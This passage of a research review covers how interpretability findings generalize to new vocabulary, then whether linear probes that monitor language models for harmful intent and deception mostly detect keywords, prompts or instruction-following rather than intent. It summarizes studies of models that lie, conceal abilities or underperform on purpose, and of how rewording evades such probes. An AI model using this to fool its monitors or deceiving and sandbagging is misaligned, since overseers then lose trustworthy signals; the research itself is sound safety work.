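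Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. A model could check either that a string had equally many opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested, and both rules gave the right answer for every training example. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. The researchers could see which rule each model had learned from strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. Some one-layer models used neither rule on these strings and relied mostly on the first bracket, although they did not do this on familiar data.

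Li and colleagues then made every attention head attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.5% on average, but on the unfamiliar strings it greatly changed accuracy in many models, sometimes raising it. The effects on the two kinds of data were only weakly correlated (0.24). They suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. They conclude that finding little effect from an intervention on familiar data is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

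Among heads whose attention on familiar data depended on whether the final position had an excess of closing brackets, 25% followed a different pattern on the unfamiliar strings. Even so, models with heads that tracked nesting on familiar data were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings.

These models are tiny and the task is artificial. The intervention also changed all heads at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one head. The unfamiliar strings contained the same two symbols as the training data, but in a new arrangement. Splitting the data by vocabulary alone would not have tested that arrangement.

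## Filler-gap sentences and negative polarity words tested on new vocabulary

Three groups of researchers have used DAS to test whether language models treat questions, relative clauses, clefts and other filler-gap sentences alike. One of them also used activation patching. All three found something the constructions share, but their results differ on whether a DAS direction still works when the words change.

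### Transfer between seven constructions

Boguraev and colleagues wrote templates for seven constructions that share the same order (filler, article, noun, verb) and in which the gap is always the verb's direct object. For example, "I know who the man liked" is complete, while its counterpart "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him".

They trained a DAS direction at every layer and every position from the filler onward in Pythia 1.4B, then repeated this in the 2.8B and 6.9B versions. In the main test, they left one construction out of the training data and tested the direction on it. If a direction learned from questions and relative clauses also makes the model predict a gap in a cleft, the constructions probably share a representation.

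The first control was subject-verb agreement in sentences like "The boys that the man liked", where information has to travel a similar distance but the output depends on grammatical number. The second reused the output words of the filler-gap sentences. The model had to predict a full stop after an intransitive verb such as "ran" and an object such as "him" after a transitive verb such as "liked". A direction that only pushed the output from "him" to a full stop would also score well on this second control.

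For each position, Boguraev and colleagues took the average ODDS at the best layer and divided it by the score on the constructions used in training. In one-clause sentences, the filler-gap scores were significantly higher than both controls at every position. This is good evidence that the directions did more than swap one output word for another. But the training and test sentences came from the same templates, so the directions could still have depended on other words in those sentences.

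In a collection of 16,622 sentences from the web, Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions but only six pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was"). When they trained on one construction at a time, directions learned from rare constructions tended to transfer less well, and rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions. Relative clauses and topicalized sentences ("Actually, the boy the man liked") were exceptions, which the researchers attribute to their unusual grammar. Early in the sentence, transfer was also better when both constructions had the same type of filler. Fillers of the same type are often the same word, "who", so part of this advantage could be lexical.

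Directions trained on sentences like "I know who the man liked" worked less well on sentences with an added clause, like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked up to "nurse", where the two types of sentence still look the same, but their scores fell at "said" and only partly recovered by "liked". A DAS direction can therefore fail because the form of the sentence has changed, even if the filler stays the same.

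### A change of animacy is also a change of words

Boguraev and colleagues also tested directions trained on sentences about people on sentences about things, and vice versa. On the usual linguistic view, this shouldn't matter. They fitted a regression to the best-layer scores, and its coefficients imply the following averages for Pythia 1.4B:

| Position | Same animacy | Different animacy | Construction in training | Construction left out |
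|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Article | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Noun | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Verb | 11.2 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

At the verb, changing animacy lowers the score by 4.3, while leaving the construction out of training lowers it by only 0.5, which isn't statistically significant. If the direction represents an open dependency, whether the sentence is a cleft or a question should matter more than whether it is about a boy or a chair.

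The drop may have a simpler explanation in the wording of the templates. Going from "I know who the man liked" to "I know what the man built" changes the filler, the verb, and the pronoun that would follow in the version without a gap (from "him" to "it"). A direction that had partly fitted "who" or "him" would produce the same drop. Boguraev and colleagues describe the effect as a possible "lexical boost", a term from psycholinguistics for people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure more readily when its words recur. Their experiment can't separate an effect of animacy from an effect of these three words.

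Kumon and Yanaka point out that some output words, such as the full stop, stay the same when animacy changes, so this isn't a strict test on new vocabulary either. Still, the regression implies a score of about 6.8 at the verb when both the animacy and the construction are new. At the filler, the score is only about 0.5 when both are new, compared with 4.0 when both are familiar.

### Three attention heads in Pythia 1B

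Two sets of attention heads could add similar information to the residual stream, and a DAS direction there would not distinguish them. Kumon and Yanaka therefore patched individual heads and MLP blocks as well as the stream. They used the same seven filler-gap constructions and eight contexts for negative polarity items: conditionals, noun phrases with "no", two kinds of question, superlatives, the quantifier "all", and two uses of "only".

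For each construction, the experiments used 200 generated training pairs, 50 in-distribution (ID) test pairs and 50 out-of-distribution (OOD) test pairs, with every pair used in both directions. Only DAS needed the training pairs. The patching results are averages over both test sets. In the control sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of", information has to travel a similar distance, but completing them requires a fact about the world.

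Pythia 1B has 16 layers with eight attention heads each. At the last word of the filler-gap sentences, only a few heads had high scores, mainly 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (the layer, counted from zero, followed by the head). The same heads had high scores in all seven constructions, while the capital-city sentences had a different pattern. The score of the residual stream at the last word rose sharply around layer 7, which contains two of these heads.

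Kumon and Yanaka infer that early MLP blocks encode the filler's role at the filler's position, middle-layer heads move this information to the verb, and later MLP blocks use it to make a prediction. Simple lexical explanations are less likely, because a head that only copied "who" should not matter in clefts, and a head that only made full stops more likely should not matter in pseudo-clefts, where the output is "is".

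The constructions also shared a small set of important heads in Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B and in Gemma 3 1B and 12B. In models with more layers, these heads came earlier. Kumon and Yanaka also applied patching to versions of Pythia saved during training. The residual-stream scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the scores for pseudo-clefts, which are much rarer, had still not reached their final level at step 10,000.

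Template sentences can be unlike anything people write, so Kumon and Yanaka repeated the patching on 20 natural sentences from the web. Heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 again had high scores. All 20 sentences contained embedded questions, a common construction, so the result still needs testing on natural examples of rarer ones such as clefts or topicalized sentences.

Kumon and Yanaka found no pattern shared across contexts for negative polarity items. In sentences with "no", some of the important attention outputs were in earlier layers than in the other contexts. Conditionals and superlatives differed in which attention outputs and MLP blocks scored highest at the last word. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that licensing combines sentence structure with the meaning of the licensor, and that models handle this combination differently in each context.

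### Amplifying the heads

A high patching score could still reflect a quirk of the templates. Kumon and Yanaka therefore multiplied the outputs of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differ minimally. The model should give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. BLiMP scores whole sentences, so an effect on one output word is less likely to explain an improvement.

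Factors above 1 raised accuracy on the filler-gap categories or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. The gains extended to sentences where the gap was a subject or a preposition's object, although the researchers had identified the heads from sentences with only direct-object gaps. Accuracy also rose noticeably in several other categories, including negative polarity and quantifiers. In subject-verb agreement, all the gains came from sentences where another phrase separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka think the heads may help with hierarchical structure in general.

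Kumon and Yanaka generated their own sentences with an extended version of BLiMP's scripts and its list of 4,275 words, so BLiMP is not a test on new vocabulary. They found similar trends on SyntaxGym, a separate benchmark with a different scoring rule, but it has only about 20 to 40 items per pattern, compared with BLiMP's 1,000.

They also don't report what happens when they amplify three other heads, so it is hard to know how much of the gain is specific to the heads they found. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) includes a suitable control in its study of agreement, applying the same intervention to four heads that specialize in linking verbs to their subjects and to four randomly chosen heads.

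In another experiment, Kumon and Yanaka amplified the filler-gap heads of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and tested it on HANS, a set of inference problems designed to catch systems that rely on superficial cues such as shared words. Accuracy rose with the factor:

| Factor | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.6% |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 52.3% |
| 1.2 | 53.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.9% |

The trend is consistent but small, and the model's accuracy remains close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kumon and Yanaka report only overall accuracy, so the gain could also come from a shift toward one label, like the one Yuan and Vlachos found.

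### Patching and DAS on new sentences

To compare the two methods on new vocabulary, Kumon and Yanaka trained DAS directions in Pythia 1B, again leaving out one construction and testing on it. The ID test set used the training vocabulary, while the OOD set used a vocabulary they describe as entirely disjoint from it.

The patching scores had the same distribution on both test sets, but DAS did not generalize to the OOD set, and this held across the filler-gap constructions. DAS also scored below patching on the ID set when Kumon and Yanaka trained it on the combined output of a layer's attention heads, especially in the early and middle layers. A researcher who relied on DAS alone would have concluded that later layers mattered more. DAS directions inside individual heads agreed better with patching, although their scores also dropped on the OOD set.

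On the OOD set, the model's activations still distinguished filler-gap sentences from the others, but the learned directions didn't capture that distinction. If the model had failed to distinguish them, patching would have had nothing to transfer, and its scores would have dropped too.

This doesn't show that new words caused the failure, because the OOD sentences also used a different template. The researchers write that DAS may have overfitted to "specific lexical or syntactic distributions". The drop that Boguraev and colleagues found after adding a clause makes the syntactic explanation a serious possibility.

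It is also unclear how much the vocabulary changed. The paper doesn't list the fillers and output words in each set. These words have few substitutes, so the test may have changed mainly nouns and verbs.

Kumon and Yanaka ran each experiment once. This matters little for patching, because the same sentences always give the same scores. But DAS starts from a random direction, so its result can vary from run to run. A drop across several constructions is unlikely to be pure chance, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much of it is noise.

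### Do different score maps mean different mechanisms?

Kumon and Yanaka base their conclusion about negative polarity on comparing maps of each component's score in each context. Bayat Makou and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such comparisons. Their automated searches found different connections for common and rare words, but the connections performed the same function.

The test started with the connections that all conditions shared and added those specific to one condition. If the added connections were specialized, they should have helped only in that condition. For subject-verb agreement in five Pythia models, they helped 94% to 99% as much in the other conditions as in their own.

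The same test detected a real difference in the small transformers the researchers had trained to follow two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorized one. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The two rules also shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. But overlap alone would have been misleading in Pythia 1.4B. When the researchers repeated the search for the copying task there with words of similar frequency, two searches shared only about 39% of their connections, although the resulting sets worked equally well.

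Their warning applies only partly to Kumon and Yanaka's maps. An automated search removes connections one at a time, so a tiny difference in the data can determine which of several equivalent routes it keeps. Kumon and Yanaka avoided this problem by patching every component separately and discarding none. But if two heads supply the same information, patching either one may have little effect. The head that matters more in conditionals might also be the one that matters less in superlatives, even if both contexts use the same mechanism.

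Differences between the sentences could also make the maps differ. The licensors are different words, so the early layers may have to detect "if", "no" and "fastest" in different ways before any common signal, such as "a polarity item can follow", could arise. The distance between the licensor and the last word also varies.

The model's preference may also be stronger in some contexts than in others. If "any" were 20 times as likely after "if" as after "while", but only three times as likely after "all" as after "some", a complete transfer would have a modified ODDS of about 6.0 in the first context and 2.2 in the second, even if the mechanism were the same. But this can't explain why different components rank highest.

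A more direct test would move activations between contexts. For example, a researcher could insert a head's output from a sentence with the licensor "if" into "This is the fast kid that had liked", which has no licensor. If "any" became more likely, the two contexts would share at least part of the signal. Training DAS on seven contexts and testing it on the eighth would address the same question, but Kumon and Yanaka report DAS results only for filler-gap sentences. They also tested only two polarity items, "any" and "ever". Their results show that no small set of components dominates in all eight contexts, but not that the model has separate mechanisms.

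Similar maps can also mislead, because head 7.5 could matter in all seven filler-gap constructions and still transmit "who" in some and "the man" in others. The maps are good evidence that the information takes the same route. To show that it also has the same form, researchers need a direction that works across constructions, which DAS is meant to find.

### New output words and other languages

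The best evidence that DAS directions can still work when the words change comes from Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained directions in one language and tested them in others, using 15 languages and four models with 1 billion to about 3.5 billion parameters. The tasks were subject-verb number agreement, choosing between pronouns such as "he" and "she", and filler-gap sentences like "I know what she saw".

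In all four models, directions transferred significantly better to other languages than to the controls, for all three tasks and at every position tested. The sentences used to train an English direction, for example, contained no Bulgarian words and did not even use the Bulgarian alphabet.

The templates for different languages are largely translations of one another. If a model represents "man" and the German "Mann" similarly, a direction that only distinguishes "man" from "men" could also work on "Mann" and "Männer". Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues argue that this wouldn't explain why transfer was better between languages with similar grammar. But they also found that grammatically similar languages tend to share more tokens and more words of common origin, which could also help a direction based on translations transfer.

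Their stronger argument comes from changing the output words. They did this in two ways, without retraining the directions:

| | Number agreement | Filler-gap sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original output words | is / are | the / . |
| Random output words | dog / give | dog / give |
| Novel output words | has / have | a / , |

The random words resemble the control task of Arora and colleagues, who trained new directions on "dog" and "give". Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues only tested whether directions trained on the original words also affected the random ones. Even a badly overfitted direction could pass this test and look specific, because a direction that only changed the output from "is" to "are" would have little effect on "dog" and "give".

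Such a direction should also have little effect on "has" and "have", so testing it on novel words can expose it. The researchers, who credit this idea to Kumon and Yanaka, did not run an equivalent test for pronouns because they lacked suitable alternatives in all the languages.

For number agreement, transfer to other languages with novel output words was significantly higher than with random ones in all 12 combinations of model and position (largest p < 10⁻¹⁸). These directions must therefore carry more than a preference for one verb form over another.

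For filler-gap sentences, the difference was significant in only four of the 12 combinations, three at the verb and one at the noun before it. None were at the filler, and one of the four models had no significant result. Scores with novel words exceeded those on the other grammatical tasks in all 12 combinations, so the directions were of some use, but this comparison tests the choice of output words less directly.

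Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues attribute this result to having filler-gap data for only seven languages and to how they normalized the scores. They divided each score by the training language's score, which was much higher for filler-gap sentences than for the other tasks, so the transfer looked weaker. Both could have contributed, but with the original output words, the same languages and the same kind of normalization gave significant differences from the random words in all 12 combinations. Part of the effect therefore seems to have depended on the original words.

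In the German and Dutch examples, the novel pair changes only one of the two output words and keeps the other ("das" in German and "hem" in Dutch). The contexts also stayed the same, so this control doesn't test whether a direction trained on "man" and "men" works for other nouns in the same language.

### A model trained on child-scale data

*Filling in the Mechanisms*, by Desai and Nair, applies DAS to a much smaller model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. They compared questions ("Who did the teacher like") with topicalized sentences ("Actually, the author the teacher liked") and repeated every experiment with at least six random seeds. These are the average ODDS scores at the best layer after the model had seen the full dataset once:

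| | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalized sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Trained on topicalized sentences | 7.8 | 9.8 |

A direction from the other construction reached 74% of the usual score on questions and 63% on topicalized sentences. The directions share something, but a good part of each was specific to its construction. The output also changes with the construction, because a question ends in a question mark and a topicalized sentence in a full stop. This could explain some of the loss, and Desai and Nair mention punctuation as a possible confound.

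They also found better transfer when the animacy matched, but the average difference was 0.67, much less than the 4.3 at the verb in Pythia 1.4B. As in that study, changing the animacy of a question meant changing "who" to "what".

The shared representation developed slowly. Scores were below 1 after one million tokens, around 3 after ten million, and above 8 only after about 50 million. Desai and Nair point out that children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months, when they have heard far less language.

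Their work also shows how much DAS results can depend on the training settings. The code of Boguraev and colleagues used 400 training examples by default, which left the directions undertrained. Scores levelled off only at around 2,000 examples. The test sentences were new, but they combined the same 50 subject nouns and 30 verbs as the training sentences, so the high scores don't show that the directions would work with other words.

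### Why the results might differ

Kumon and Yanaka report that DAS failed on new sentences, while the other studies report that it transferred to new constructions, output words or languages. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested which of them does.

| Study | What changed between training and test | DAS score reported |
|---|---|---|
| Boguraev and colleagues (2025) | Construction, animacy, number of clauses | Mainly the best layer |
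| Kumon and Yanaka | Construction, then also vocabulary and template | Every layer |
| Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues | Language, output words | Mainly the best layer |
| Desai and Nair | Construction, animacy | Mainly the best layer |

The most obvious difference between the test sets is that only Kumon and Yanaka's combined a new vocabulary with a new template in the same language. The multilingual templates were designed to match, so a direction that depended on word order could still transfer from English to Bulgarian but might fail on a new English template. In that case, the results would be compatible, and the failure Kumon and Yanaka found would be more syntactic than lexical.

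The scores are also hard to compare because taking the maximum over layers can hide a widespread failure. Suppose a direction scores 2, 5, 6 and 7 in four layers on familiar sentences and 0, 1, 1 and 6 on new ones. The average falls from 5 to 2, but the maximum falls only from 7 to 6. Kumon and Yanaka would see low scores in most layers, while the other researchers would report that 86% of the effect had transferred. The best layer for predictions at the verb may also be a late one, where it is easiest to confuse a grammatical distinction with a choice of output word. Reporting the best OOD score for each position in Kumon and Yanaka's data would show how much of the disagreement comes from taking the maximum.

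Differences in training are a less likely explanation. Desai and Nair needed more examples than usual, but Kumon and Yanaka saw largely the same trends when they doubled the number of training steps. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues trained only on sentences that the model handled correctly, but Kumon and Yanaka don't mention such a filter. If Pythia 1B made many mistakes on the training sentences, its directions might have been worse from the start.

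The choice of model probably matters least. Kumon and Yanaka ran the DAS comparison on Pythia 1B, while Boguraev and colleagues found successful transfer in Pythia 1.4B and very similar results in the two larger versions. DAS directions are unlikely to become robust between 1 and 1.4 billion parameters. The multilingual models differ more in design and training data, and learning many languages could lead a model to represent grammar in a way that depends less on particular words.

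None of the four studies replaced the nouns and verbs while keeping the language, template, fillers and output words the same. That comparison would show most directly whether DAS had fitted the vocabulary.

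## Keyword reliance in probes for harmful intent and deception

Researchers also use linear probes to judge whether a request to a model is harmful, or whether the model's answer is a lie. These probes need little extra compute because they use activations that the model computes anyway, and they often classify nearly every held-out example correctly. But this accuracy doesn't establish that they detect harmful intent or deception. For example, a probe can do just as well by detecting words that are common in harmful requests.

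### How detecting words can pass for detecting intent

Suppose 90 of 100 harmful prompts contain an alarming word such as "kill" or "bomb", while only two of 100 harmless prompts do. Attention heads carry information about these words to the last token, where the probe reads the activations. A probe that responds only to this information classifies 188 of the 200 prompts correctly, or 94%. It will also get 94% on a second dataset with different authors and topics, as long as alarming words appear at the same rates in its harmful and harmless prompts. Testing on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", would expose the problem. If 90 of the 100 harmless prompts contained one, accuracy would fall to 50%.

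Many studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, random scores have 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking has 0. In the invented example, AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

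### Separating phrasing from trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last-layer activation at the final token of each prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The researchers tested the probes on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three unfamiliar datasets. Dolly contains harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones. These are the accuracies for Gemma 3 4B:

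| Harmful training data | Held-out prompts | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |

The probes failed mainly by missing harmful prompts, and using larger models didn't help. When trained on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged only 0.5% of HarmBench prompts. A probe that labeled every prompt harmless would score 0% on a dataset of harmful prompts, so these low accuracies don't imply that the probes ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones. A badly placed threshold could explain some of the misses.

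The misses alone don't show that the probes relied on alarming words either, since a probe that responded to any mention of bombs or hacking should have caught many of these prompts. Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based only on counts of words and short phrases got 84% to 100% of held-out prompts right. Word counts were enough to solve the original task, but this doesn't prove that the probes relied on them.

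Two further experiments separate phrasing from vocabulary more directly. For the first, Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and a harmful dataset such as AdvBench. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased these cleaned prompts. Both versions are harmless, so a good probe should flag neither. The table gives the share it did flag for AdvBench:

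| Model | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The probes still flagged about three-quarters of the prompts after the harmful content was removed. Paraphrasing stopped most of these false alarms, so the phrasing must have caused many of them. However, GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some false alarms may have come from the odd text or from word pieces shared with the originals, both of which paraphrasing would also have removed. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would be a useful control, because a probe that relied only on phrasing should stop flagging those too.

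The other experiment used harmless prompts from XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process", that contain alarming words. The probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of them. This is good evidence that trigger words matter, although the "How to" phrasing may have contributed. Comparing the example with "How to stop a Python process" would isolate the effect of "kill".

When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They could therefore make a distinction that the probes missed. The comparison didn't include the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so it doesn't show whether direct questions would avoid the same false alarms.

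### Why an AUROC below 0.10 is surprising

*The Illusion of Intent* describes probes for malicious intent as sophisticated keyword counters. Removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

A fall to 0.5 would have been easier to understand, since it would mean the probe had no usable information left. But it wouldn't have proved that the probe counted keywords. Deleting "kill" from "How do I kill my neighbour?" also deletes the harmful meaning, so even a perfect detector of intent should fail on the remaining text.

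An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe scored a harmless prompt above a harmful one in more than 90% of pairs. The probe still separated the two groups very well, but in the wrong order, so the groups must have differed in something other than the deleted words.

Suppose a probe's score is the sum of contributions from alarming words and from the rest of the prompt. Harmful prompts get 6 from alarming words and −2 from the rest, for a score of 4. Harmless prompts have no alarming words and score −1. Without the alarming words, harmful prompts score −2, lower than harmless ones, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The act of deleting words could also reverse the ranking if it made harmful prompts shorter or less grammatical and the probe scored such prompts lower. Deleting the same number of neutral words from both groups would help distinguish these explanations.

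The paper also introduces a test in which harmful and harmless prompts share their vocabulary but differ in intent. An invented pair of this kind is:

- Help me stop him before he hurts my sister.
- Help me hurt him before he stops my sister.

The two prompts use the same words apart from the verb endings. A probe that only counted words would give both nearly the same score, and its AUROC over many such pairs would be about 0.5. This test is fairer than deletion because the prompts remain natural and the harmful ones remain harmful. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on this test. A good score would still need careful interpretation, because a probe could respond to the phrase "hurt him" without representing who intends what.

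### Technical terms in harmless conversations

Some probes monitor a conversation token by token, which gives a single technical term many chances to raise an alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in biology and chemistry. False alarms persisted even when the training data contained plenty of harmless technical text, so the researchers looked at how probes combine token scores.

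One existing probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, then uses softmax during training to give high-scoring windows more weight. If 99 windows score −2 and one containing a technical term scores 6, that one window gets about 97% of the weight. He, Sel and colleagues instead averaged the eight highest-scoring windows and penalized uneven scores in harmless conversations.

They measured performance with a version of AUROC that concentrates on false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method raised the score from 63.9% to 68.0% when the harmless examples were chats about chemistry, and from 83.7% to 87.6% when they were about other subjects. The gap between chemistry and other subjects remained about 20 percentage points. It narrowed from 19 to 17 points on Qwen3 8B and from 16 to 12 on Gemma 2 9B.

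This gap doesn't measure keyword reliance alone. Chemistry chats resemble requests about chemical weapons in topic as well as vocabulary, so they might be harder to classify even for a probe that ignored individual words.

### Evidence that probes can detect more than keywords

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for harmful requests transferred well to labels from an outside source. Their AUROC was between 0.873 and 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-count baseline that gives rarer words more weight. Simple word counts therefore can't explain the probes' performance on that source.

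But the baseline treats "kill" and "murder" as unrelated, while a language model is likely to give them similar vectors. A probe could therefore learn to detect many related alarming words from a few examples without detecting intent. Testing the same probes on pairs of texts that share vocabulary but differ in intent would check for this.

Li, Yang and colleagues also trained separate probes to predict whether the model's reply would be unsafe. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B refused a request for a graphic description of domestic violence. The probe for harmful requests correctly scored this example high, at 0.998, and the probe for unsafe replies correctly scored it low, at 0.069.

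On Llama, the probe for unsafe replies had an AUROC of 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it must have used more than the difference between harmful and harmless requests. It could still have relied on wording if some phrasings of a harmful request make a refusal more likely.

### Deception probes and different kinds of lie

A deception probe may respond to features common in situations where people lie, rather than to deception itself. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, lists high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas, role-play and negative sentiment. Moving to a new dataset often changes several of these at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of vocabulary.

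Even perfect transfer between subjects doesn't prove that a probe detects deception. *Rift* (2026) trained each probe on lies and honest answers about one subject (geography, science or history), then tested it on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000. The probes didn't need the vocabulary of any one subject, but all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognize it.

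Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, instead of training linear probes. AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

Detectors trained on cases where a model denied it could handle ASCII material transferred well to cases where it deliberately played chess badly. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on surface similarity. But the ASCII and chess cases both involve hiding an ability, which is a distinct kind of lie, so the good transfer could also reflect what the model was concealing.

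Some of the responses labeled as lies may not be lies. A model playing a company spokesperson may be staying in character, and one that changes its answer to agree with a user may have been unsure of its first answer. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with fuller information. If the remaining labels for role-play are often wrong, even a perfect lie detector would score poorly on those examples. These results therefore don't establish that the probes fail because they rely on keywords.

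### Do instruction pairs capture intent?

Researchers often train deception probes by putting the same factual statements after two opposing instructions, such as "You are an honest AI assistant" and "You are a deceptive AI assistant". The probe learns to predict which instruction came before a statement from the activations on that statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

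Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent more than the content of the statements. The choice of facts used to train the probes made little difference, which supports the claim about content. The claim about intent is harder to establish because many of the instruction pairs differ in words such as "honest" and "deceptive", so intent and wording change together. The choice of instructions also mattered much more than it should have if all the probes had detected one general intention to deceive.

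They explain this by proposing that different instructions capture different kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and forgery. They tested this on 16 synthetic datasets, each designed to elicit one kind, with prompts worded differently from the training instructions. The matching probe beat a general deception probe on 12 of the 16 datasets. It ranked among the best three probes on eight datasets, compared with about three datasets expected by chance. This is some evidence that the probes capture more than the exact wording of the instructions, although a probe and its matching dataset could still share related vocabulary.

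On ten other datasets, the general probe's average AUROC was 0.689. Its scores ranged from 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince a user of something to 0.374 on a test in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this required the test labels. A single probe chosen on separate examples averaged 0.721.

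von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found another possible explanation for what instruction pairs teach a probe. They collected false answers from Llama 3.3 70B playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist, and true answers from the same model as an ordinary assistant. One instruction-pair probe ranked true answers above false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But the two kinds of answer also came after different system prompts. When both followed the character's prompt, AUROC fell to 0.438.

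The drop shows that the first result depended heavily on the difference in prompts, but not whether the probe responded to particular words, to the role as a whole or to something else that changed with the prompt.

A further test makes a non-lexical explanation more concrete. In one item, the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets, and the user asks for 7 + 6. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Other items require parentheses instead, so a preference for one type of bracket can't explain the result. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually ranked wrong answers that followed the rule above correct answers that broke it.

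The probe therefore seems to track whether an answer follows instructions, a shortcut that doesn't depend on particular words. This complicates the claim that instruction pairs capture intent, because a true statement made after an instruction to deceive is also disobedient. Compliance can't explain every failure, though. On Gemma 4 31B, a different probe passed this test and two others almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

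### A few components that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe could transfer better if it used only part of the activations. They trained probes on role-played lies in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three other datasets. AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm an earlier lie about insider trading, 0.706 when it first had to report the trade, and 0.606 when it deliberately did badly on a task.

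Yoo and Skapars then represented the role-play activations by their top 100 principal components. For each new dataset, they searched for the components that transferred best, and needed only eight to 15 on average. Probes using these components, with weights still learned from role-play alone, reached 0.929 on the report of the trade and 0.832 on deliberate underperformance.

These figures are an upper bound because the search used labels from the new datasets. To avoid using those labels, Yoo and Skapars had GPT-5 mini read examples from both ends of each component and rate how well the contrast would transfer. The 19 highest-rated components gave an AUROC of 0.881 on the report of the trade, recovering 78% of the possible improvement, and 0.662 on deliberate underperformance, recovering 25%.

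The components that transferred may still have relied on lexical cues. The search selected one of them for both datasets because it helped detect lies in each. GPT-5 mini described it as a contrast between denials and specific admissions that was still partly lexical. The search also selected another component for both datasets, but GPT-5 mini rated it only three out of ten because it seemed to contrast words about medical leave with words about projects. These descriptions come from reading examples, and nobody tested whether the components still responded when the words were changed.

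The experiment shows that the role-play activations contained information that could help detect other lies. A probe trained on the full activations gave too much weight to directions that worked only for role-play. Its poor transfer therefore can't show that the model lacks a more general representation of deception.

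## Telling an overfitted method from a model that really uses the shortcut

A finding can fail on new words because the method overfitted or because the model itself relies on the old words. If the model relies on them, a word-specific mechanism is the correct finding. Researchers can investigate this by asking three questions in order:

1. Does the model still behave correctly when the words change?
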